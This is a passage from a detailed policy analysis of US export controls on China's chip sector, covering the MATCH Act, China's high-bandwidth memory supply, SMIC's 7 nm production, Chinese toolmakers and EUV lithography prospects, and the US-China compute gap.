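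The Dutch government objects most strongly to the Act's reach beyond American borders, which it calls unacceptable between partners. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far", and flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten presented the dispute as a European one, saying Europe must decide its own economic future. The Dutch have accepted the security argument for controls since 2023, so they are mainly disputing who sets them.

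The American threat could work, since the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML machines in 2024 after BIS had claimed authority over them. But that change cost ASML little, so it was easier for the Dutch to accept than a ban covering most of China's chip industry would be.

ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the new restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right about the risk, because China has already written rules that would let it withhold rare earths from makers of advanced chips and has shown that it will use such controls. Beijing had protested in July, when the three bills entered the defence bill, that the restrictions threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

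The delay is another problem, because the Act could increase sales to China before it reduces them. If the president signed the bill on December 31 and the 150 days began then, the allies would have until May 30, 2027. By that date, Chinese companies would have had more than ten months' warning, counting from when the bill's supporters moved to attach it to the defence package. In 2024 they used a shorter warning to stockpile HBM. A long notice period is hard to avoid if Washington wants allied governments to change their own laws. The servicing provision partly makes up for the delay, because stockpiled machines would still need maintenance.

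On December 9, 2026, the Act was not yet law. The day before, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that the Act might have to wait until the new year, but the House and Senate drafts of the defence bill, released later that day, included it. The drafts had identical wording on export controls, and a vote was possible that week. Both chambers still had to pass the same bill, and the president had to sign it.

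### Restriction or bargaining?

Since 2025 US policy has mixed the two. The administration has traded away, or sold access to, peripheral parts of the control system: chip-design software, the Affiliates Rule and some of Nvidia's chips. It has been much less willing to bargain over memory and tools. China reportedly asked for HBM and did not get it, and SK hynix could not get tools for Dalian even with a prospective $45 billion investment.

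Neither government treats the truce as a promise to stop adding controls. China published its draft on memory technology three weeks after the September talks, and BIS restricted overseas data centres a week after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium five days after the data-centre rule took effect, though it could have restored the ban in response. Each side seems to accept some new restrictions as long as the other keeps its most damaging measures suspended.

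The MATCH Act would test that arrangement, because a president can suspend a BIS rule during trade talks, as Trump did in 2025, but would find it harder to suspend a duty that Congress wrote into law. The Act could take effect just as the current suspensions expire in January 2027, when China will have to decide whether to renew its own suspensions.

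## China's supply of high-bandwidth memory since the ban

Chinese companies bought millions of HBM stacks before the ban took effect, and Huawei built most of its 2025 AI chips with them. In 2026 that stockpile ran down, and Chinese factories could replace only part of it. Huawei still made more AI chips than in 2025, but about half of them used slower memory instead of HBM.

### The stock from before the ban

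Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated that Samsung had supplied China with 11.4 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between BIS's announcement and the date by which sellers had to comply. Other suppliers and channels brought the total to about 13 million. The Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so this was enough for

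13,000,000 / 8 = about 1.6 million chips

The last month's shipments alone would be enough for 875,000 chips, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025.

AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million stacks but attributes all of them to Samsung. It values the final 7 million at more than $1 billion, or at least $140 a stack.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. The 653,000 910Cs in their forecast for that year would need 5.2 million stacks if every package worked, and 7.5 million if three in ten failed. Huawei also needed memory for its older 910B chips, and Baidu had bought part of the stock. How long the memory lasted therefore depends heavily on how many packages failed, which outsiders can only guess.

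Huawei's stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that Huawei had enough left for another 430,000 910C chips in 2026, including some memory smuggled in during 2025. This casts doubt on a claim by Patel and colleagues that a lack of HBM held back Huawei's production in 2025, when it had enough processors for almost 1.2 million chips. However, Huawei may have been rationing its stock.

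### CXMT's path from HBM2 to HBM3E

Once the stock is gone, China's only large legal source of separate HBM is its own factories, and CXMT is the most important producer. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* cited a DIGITIMES report that CXMT had started two years before its 2026 target, but "mass production" overstated the scale. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025.

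CXMT had more trouble with HBM3. It sent samples to Huawei and planned volume production for 2026, according to Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei*. But in January 2026 TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* still described its HBM as in early verification. TrendForce blamed technical barriers and official pressure to use Chinese suppliers, so part of the delay may come from Beijing's own policy. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 until the second half of the year. In June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

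The news site The Information reported in August that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing it, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. In October, two people familiar with the work told Reuters that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E worked, according to Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. SK hynix's yield is around 70%.

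In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK hynix's HBM3 than to SK hynix's HBM3E, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, according to The Investor, and both it and Samsung had moved on to HBM4 by 2026. CXMT is two years behind by first production dates alone. The Information's sources put the gap at three to five years, which is more realistic because CXMT has not yet matched the quality or volume that SK hynix reached in 2024.

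Fujian Jinhua, the DRAM maker that BIS listed in 2018, is developing HBM2 on older production processes, according to TrendForce.

### Why CXMT loses three stacks in four

A memory maker can lose HBM at two points. It first tests the dies while they are still on the wafer and throws away the bad ones. Then it stacks the good dies, and some of the stacks fail. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's yields for eight-die HBM3 at roughly 35% in the first step and 70% in the second:

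0.35 × 0.70 = about 25%

Testing dies before stacking them is essential at such yields. If CXMT stacked untested dies, a stack would work only if all eight were good, and the chance of that is 0.35⁸, or about 2 in 10,000.

Errors compound in the stacking step too. If each attachment is equally likely to succeed, a 70% yield for eight dies means that CXMT attaches each die successfully about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, its yield would fall to 59% for 12 dies and 49% for 16. Even the leading companies struggle with cracked dies and heat in 12-die HBM4, according to Wang and colleagues.

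CXMT loses still more in the first step. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter performance requirements, so more of them fail. The industry normally gets yields of 85 to 90% on mature DRAM processes of the generation CXMT uses.

US controls on equipment explain some of these losses. The December 2024 rule restricted the best machines for etching through-silicon vias, and suppliers also face limits on advanced bonding machines, which press each die into place with heat. Patel and colleagues considered the bonding restrictions fairly unimportant, because older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. They thought the etching machines were critical, but wrote that CXMT could still get leading ones from Japanese suppliers. AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

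Inexperience therefore seems to be holding down CXMT's yields considerably, as it did SMIC's in its first years at 7 nm. If so, yields should improve with practice. The equipment controls would matter more later, when CXMT needs more and better machines to expand, though by then Chinese toolmakers may be able to supply some of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing machines to assemble HBM. AI Frontiers points out that the 2024 controls left out equipment for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM will probably need.

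### Two forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. In February 2026 AI Frontiers forecast enough Chinese HBM for about 600,000 chips. Both used eight stacks per chip, so the sum is

chips = stacks × share of finished packages that work / 8

| | Patel and colleagues | AI Frontiers |
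|---|---|---|
| Companies included | CXMT | CXMT and other Chinese makers |
| Stacks in 2026 | 2 million | 7 million |
| Packages that work | All | 70% |
| Chips | 250,000 | 612,500 |
| Chips if 70% of packages work | 175,000 | 612,500 |

The top of the first range, 300,000 chips, would take 2.4 million stacks, so "about 2 million" must be a loose figure.

AI Frontiers gives its 7 million as "dies", but the sum only works if they are stacks. Seven million dies would make 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough for just 77,000 chips. (The figure has nothing to do with the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024.)

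The forecasts differ because one assumes three and a half times as many stacks as the other. Packaging losses only narrow the gap. AI Frontiers included more companies, but the speed of CXMT's expansion probably matters more. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. About 600 dies of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer. With the yields above, each wafer gives

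600 × 0.35 / 8 × 0.70 = about 18 working stacks

CXMT would make 1.1 million stacks a year at 5,000 wafers a month and 6.6 million at 30,000, which is close to the higher forecast. But it would reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and wafers take months to become finished stacks, so the higher forecast looks about a year too early.

### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It breaks the total down by the memory in each chip.

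| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stock from before the ban, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to the estimated 240,000. Their prediction that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer chips in total in 2026 than in 2025 seems wrong. They underestimated how long the foreign stock would last, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei put it into half its chips. AI Frontiers's forecast of domestic output was much too high, probably because it assumed mainly HBM3, which CXMT could not yet make reliably.

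The 950DT and the 910C are different chips, so comparing the number of memory stacks is fairer than comparing the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes a 96 GB version of the 950DT. If each stack holds 16 GB, as in the 910C, each chip needs six stacks, and 240,000 chips contain 1.4 million. If three packages in ten failed, Huawei would have used about 2 million stacks, the number Patel and colleagues had forecast.

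The 240,000 comes from a model of the supply chain, though, and the true number may be lower. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

### Huawei's own memory

In September 2025 Huawei announced that it would use its own HBM, but it has not named the manufacturer. AI Frontiers suggests that it is CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and XMC, the YMTC subsidiary on the Entity List, supply the memory for most 950DTs. As long as Huawei does not name its supplier, BIS will find it harder to tell which plant's equipment to restrict.

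Some of this memory may not be HBM. The 950PR has 128 GB of what Huawei calls custom memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

Huawei designed the 950PR to read prompts, where memory speed matters less. The 950DT has the same processor dies but gets the scarce HBM, up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s, and is meant for generating text. For one user of a 70-billion-parameter model stored in one-byte format, the limits would be

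950PR: 1,600 / 70 = about 23 tokens per second

950DT: 4,000 / 70 = about 57 tokens per second

An operator can use both, with one group of chips processing prompts and another generating answers. This reduces the amount of HBM needed for the same work but does not eliminate the need for it, and running models that reason at length still takes many 950DTs.

Huawei also hopes to get more performance from each stack. It plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the memory that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Wang and colleagues expect such custom designs to close China's gap in bandwidth, since Huawei and CXMT do not have to wait for the industry to agree on a standard. A better design could help a great deal if the shortage is in stacks, but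 a company that already loses three stacks in four will probably not find denser connections easier to make.

CXMT is also looking for alternatives to HBM. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) cites a Korean report that the company is turning to custom DRAM that combines memory and logic in three dimensions. Samsung and SK hynix are more cautious about such products because their existing products are so profitable. Chinese companies have made several sample chips, but nobody has shown that these chips can match HBM for running AI models, or what their yields would be in volume production.

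### The ban and the global shortage

China is short of HBM partly because of the ban and partly because HBM is scarce worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. Even if the United States lifted the ban, Huawei would have to outbid these companies for memory.

Some estimates of the ban's effect don't account for limits on how much HBM China could have bought without it. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for all the processors that Chinese plants could produce. That would have taken 40 million stacks, three times as many as China bought before the ban. Samsung had millions of stacks to sell to China in 2024 partly because it had failed to win orders for Western AI chips. By 2026 it was supplying HBM4, and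 all three leading producers were short of capacity.

Prices are a better guide, because a worldwide shortage raises the price for every buyer, whereas the ban raises it only in China. Popa cites Reuters' sources as saying that HBM from unofficial channels could cost Chinese companies several times more. The Next Web's *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (2026) relays a report by The Information that smugglers were bringing Samsung and SK hynix memory into China in unknown quantities. The same report put the price of one HBM3E unit in China at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the export rules.

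The $4,000 figure comes from a single broker. It also overstates the effect of the ban, because large buyers elsewhere usually have long-term contracts and pay less than someone who needs a few units quickly. The timing of the price rise is still informative. HBM3E was fairly cheap in China in late 2025, almost a year after the ban took effect, and its price rose as the old stock ran down and the global shortage got worse.

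Chinese AI chips have become more expensive too. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. If a unit of HBM3E holds 24 GB, as in Nvidia's H200, the 144 GB 950DT would need six. At the broker's price, six units would cost $24,000, almost two-thirds of Huawei's quoted price for the card.

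The shortage also makes the ban more effective by giving CXMT a reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, and Wang and colleagues say a wafer of it yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway, but CXMT will give up a lot of profit if it complies.

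Even allowing for the shortage, the ban has probably deprived Huawei of much memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. If Huawei could buy an amount equal to 3% of Nvidia's supply, its own supply would roughly triple. Chinese buyers who will pay several times the normal price could surely get that much on an open market. Beijing seems to see the problem the same way. Patel and colleagues point out that when it asked Washington to loosen controls on HBM in 2025, it did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

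Huawei probably chose slower memory for the 950PR to prepare for the ban, rather than because of the global shortage. The chip was already in mass production at the start of 2026, so Huawei must have settled on the design well before then, when the shortage was new or had not begun.

The effect should weaken as Chinese production grows. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would give it 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028. It thinks that around then the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will start to limit the company more than its memory supply does.

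## China's chip plants and toolmakers since the ban

SMIC has expanded its production of 7 nm chips despite the equipment controls, but it still prints them on ASML's machines. Chinese toolmakers now supply much of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese plants buy. The toolmakers are only beginning to deliver immersion lithography machines, and no Chinese EUV machine has made a working chip.

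### How much SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. In 2023, an industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process about 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined.

SMIC's 2026 results are consistent with this growth, though they also cover older chips. In the second quarter, SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity and its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with about 91% coming from China, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

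Huawei is also building its own plants. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after buying almost none. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these plants could together overtake SMIC in 2026. But in August James still described SMIC as China's only contract chipmaker at the 7 nm level, so Huawei's plants had probably not reached that volume.

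### Yield at 7 nm and beyond

If defects fall at random and each one ruins a chip, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, roughly double TSMC's figure for its 5 nm and 6 nm processes. The table applies both figures to the sizes of the Apple phone chip and the Nvidia A100.

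| Die | SMIC, D = 0.14 | TSMC, D = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 98 mm² | 87% | 93% |
| AI chip, 826 mm² | 31% | 56% |

The SMIC column may be too favourable. CSIS suggested a 50% yield for SMIC's phone chips in 2023, which would imply five times as many defects as the column assumes. Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor in September 2025. The formula also does not account for chips that work but run too slowly to sell.

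Even at a yield of 31%, SMIC could make the 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 with a fifth of its estimated capacity for that year, if each chip had two dies as large as the A100's. Huawei would need 3 million good dies. At 66 dies per wafer, 31% of them good, SMIC would have to process about 12,000 wafers a month. At half that yield, it would need two-fifths of its capacity.

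The calculation supports Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC's output would stop limiting Huawei's production. They had expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by mid-2026. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls, and without them it depends much more on SMIC.

Smaller designers are worse off. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, write that SMIC's 7nm capacity limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than design ability does. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips, which are smaller and therefore easier to make at a profit.

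SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on N+3, a process one step past its 7 nm one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. But in June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* found that SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Both can be true, because Huawei cannot buy from TSMC and may accept a yield that other phone makers would refuse. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips.

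Multi-patterning explains much of the difficulty. The most demanding layers of a 7 nm chip need about 19 masks without EUV and about 10 with it, according to one published comparison. Each mask carries the pattern for one exposure. Patterns are finer at 5 nm, so alignment errors do more damage.

Huawei is trying to get more out of the same machines through chip design. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said in October 2026 that China still relied on DUV while its researchers worked on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei's newest phone chips use "logic folding", which departs from a flat layout to shorten wires and pack transistors more densely. This can make a chip faster, but it does not let SMIC print finer features.

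### From prototype to production

People often confuse three achievements when they make claims about Chinese tools. The first is a prototype that does its main job, such as producing EUV light or printing a few lines, but only in a laboratory. The second is acceptance by a chip plant, which first runs test wafers for months to check that the machine stays aligned, keeps up its speed and does not add defects. The third is volume production, which requires many such tools to run almost continuously at a yield that covers the plant's costs, unless the government pays the difference.

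These stages can be many years apart. ASML shipped demonstration EUV machines from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and a volume-production machine in 2017. Samsung and TSMC first used EUV commercially in 2019. ASML could have announced a "working EUV machine" at any point in those 13 years.

A tool can also get stuck at the first stage. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but never achieved sustained sales. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had verified Chinese lithography equipment but no chipmaker had dared to use it.

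### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

Chinese toolmakers accounted for 35% of equipment purchases by Chinese plants in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Tom's Hardware attributes these figures, and the shares in the table, to China's semiconductor industry association.

| Tool type | Chinese makers | Share of home market, 2025 | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | Over 40% | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
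| Deposition | Naura, SiCarrier | Over 40% | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Cleaning | ACM Research | No separate figure | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier and others | 25% | KLA |
| Lithography | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% | ASML, Nikon, Canon |

Naura, the largest of these companies, took in about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Measured in yuan, that was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. Tom's Hardware ranks it fifth in the world, ahead of KLA, though TechInsights still ranks KLA in the top five. AMEC, the etching specialist that BIS once treated as a trusted customer, increased its revenue and profit by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning machines, sold $901 million of equipment that year.

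SiCarrier is newer and harder to assess. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2024. In March 2025 the company showed about 30 tools at a trade fair, and by September it reportedly had orders worth over 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. Patel and colleagues say Huawei created SiCarrier to copy foreign tools. Huawei denies any affiliation, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

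Chinese toolmakers' market share is a poor guide to the quality of their tools. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so the Chinese share will probably rise even if the tools do not improve. A plant can also use Chinese machines for the easy layers and foreign ones for the hard layers. Chinese companies can surely supply more of a 7 nm plant's advanced tool types than the 10% or less that experts estimated in 2023, but the purchase figures do not show how much more.

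Before the 2022 restrictions, the flash-memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies, and it is now moving towards plants with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC has to make these tools work because it has lost its American suppliers. But flash memory, with its stacked layers, depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography, so the change would be much harder for a logic plant such as SMIC's.

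Inspection is probably the most serious weakness among the tools in the table, apart from lithography. Plants struggle to raise their yield when they cannot find defects, and multi-patterning adds alignments to check. Chinese toolmakers also still buy components abroad. Patel and colleagues mention VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum parts that Switzerland does not stop from selling to China.

In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were calling for national consolidation, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses, but they also know the machines better than outside analysts do.

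### China's first immersion machines

The 18% share for lithography is misleading because it more likely counts machines, most of them for older chips and packaging, than money. ASML sold $27.5 billion worth of machines in 2025, about a third of that, or roughly $9 billion, to China. For an 18% share by value, Chinese companies would have needed about $2 billion in lithography sales. That would equal 125 machines at the price of one SMEE machine the government ordered that December, about $16 million. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* finds that SMEE has its largest share in i-line machines, which use light of a longer wavelength than DUV.

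A new state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, took over China's attempt to make immersion machines, absorbing teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML ships about 130 a year. In late July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five.

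The chip plants had only begun to test the machines, although The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, said they were in mass production. Analysts at JP Morgan objected that making a few machines proves little about yield, alignment or speed over thousands of wafers. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-generation chips with one exposure per layer and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Aishengna has not disclosed the machine's speed or overlay (alignment accuracy). Without a good overlay figure, the 7 nm claim shows only that the machine might make some working chips at that level.

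The machines also depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Delayed supplies of Japanese components limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

Three foreign companies hold more than 80% of the market for the type of laser used in these lithography machines. Beijing RSLaser's prototype is aimed at 65 nm and 90 nm chips. Plants also need equipment that coats the wafer with resist before exposure and develops the resist afterwards. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for this equipment in 2022, and the Chinese supplier Kingsemi has reached only the 28 nm level. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. If the United States persuaded Japan to stop selling these goods, Chinese plants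 could not easily use even a lithography machine made entirely in China.

Huawei has made chip plants more likely to adopt Chinese lithography machines. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps them place their tools with SMIC and others, according to Stanciuc. AI Futures Project had identified chipmakers' reluctance to use the machines as a major obstacle, because a toolmaker needs data from real wafers to improve its machine. A plant that can get an ASML machine has little reason to risk its yield on a Chinese one unless a large customer or the government insists.

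SMIC can keep expanding on its ASML machines, perhaps by more than AI Futures Project assumes. The group argues that China cannot add 7 nm capacity without more imports or advanced machines of its own. But at ASML's rated speed of 275 wafers an hour, one machine working 500 hours a month can make 19 exposures on each of about 7,200 wafers, so eleven machines could handle 80,000 wafers a month. A real plant would need several times as many, because machines rarely run at their rated speed and other layers need exposures too. Still, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Many are in plants for memory or older chips, but SMIC may be able to move some of its own to 7 nm production.

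If so, maintenance will matter more than the number of machines. Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, has said the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot use controlled American spare parts. Chinese plants already use independent engineers and unofficial parts dealers. The MATCH Act could ban servicing, which would test how well the plants can manage without ASML.

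### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype, finished in early 2025, filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

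By August 2026 the prototype had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Yu's remarks in October gave no sign of a breakthrough either.

The light source is one of the main problems. Resist needs a certain amount of light to form a pattern, so a weak source makes each exposure slower. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a source that it said used 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports its output as 15 watts. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so a machine with the Chinese source would take around 40 times as long to give a wafer the same amount of light. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, but exposure would still take six times as long as with ASML's sources.

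Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its light source, which is only one part of an EUV machine, within three to five years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

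### How long lithography will hold China back

China missed its own deadline for making immersion lithography machines. Its Made in China 2025 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Recent forecasts vary widely, partly because they cover different milestones.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
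|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm chip production, 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production, 2037–2044 |
| UBS | High-volume production of machines, about 2028–2031 | Not within a decade |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | None | Working chips, around 2030 |

Patel's forecast for EUV is compatible with that of AI Futures Project, though it sounds far more optimistic. ASML had "pre-commercial" EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, so a Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 could still be a decade from large-scale use.

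AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges, for example, that Yuliangsheng's 2025 machine matched what ASML had in 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began selling such chips three years later. Adding 8 and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036. Other starting points widen the range to 2032–2038.

ASML's history is a weak guide to how fast a Chinese toolmaker could progress. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take its machines apart, and have generous state funding. They can also use AI to write software and run simulations, which ASML could not do in the 2010s. But their suppliers are much less experienced than Zeiss was, and export controls limit the other equipment they need for testing.

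The earlier dates seem more likely for immersion machines. TSMC had to develop a 7 nm process as well as wait for suitable machines, whereas SMIC already has one and only needs a Chinese machine that can do the same job as ASML's. China has no such advantage with EUV, because no Chinese plant has used it in production. Unless the Shenzhen project does far better than outside analysts expect, China will probably have to make its best chips by multi-patterning until well into the 2030s.

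At 7 nm, the outlook depends more on yield, inspection tools and maintaining ASML's machines. Chinese companies could make progress in all three areas within a few years. The first serious test of a domestic replacement should come in 2027, when Aishengna hopes to deliver 20 machines and SMIC aims to start using Yuliangsheng's design on its production lines.

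## Have the controls slowed Chinese frontier AI?

BIS restricted memory and chipmaking tools partly to slow China's development of advanced AI. This works only if the restrictions leave China with fewer or worse AI chips, the chip shortage leaves its AI developers short of computing power, and that shortage makes their models weaker or later. The HBM ban has already deprived Huawei of a lot of memory. China also has far less computing power than the United States, though the controls are only one reason. Its best models are mostly three to eight months behind the best American ones on sale, and it is very hard to tell how large that gap would be without the controls.

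### How much compute China has

Researchers have to estimate national compute from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think the countries' shares are roughly right. They assign each machine to the country where it is located, so a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian.

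Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Any such count probably misses some smuggled chips.

The gap is wider for chips that China makes itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM at 73 times in 2026. If the two estimates cover the same period, Huawei is further behind in memory than in compute.

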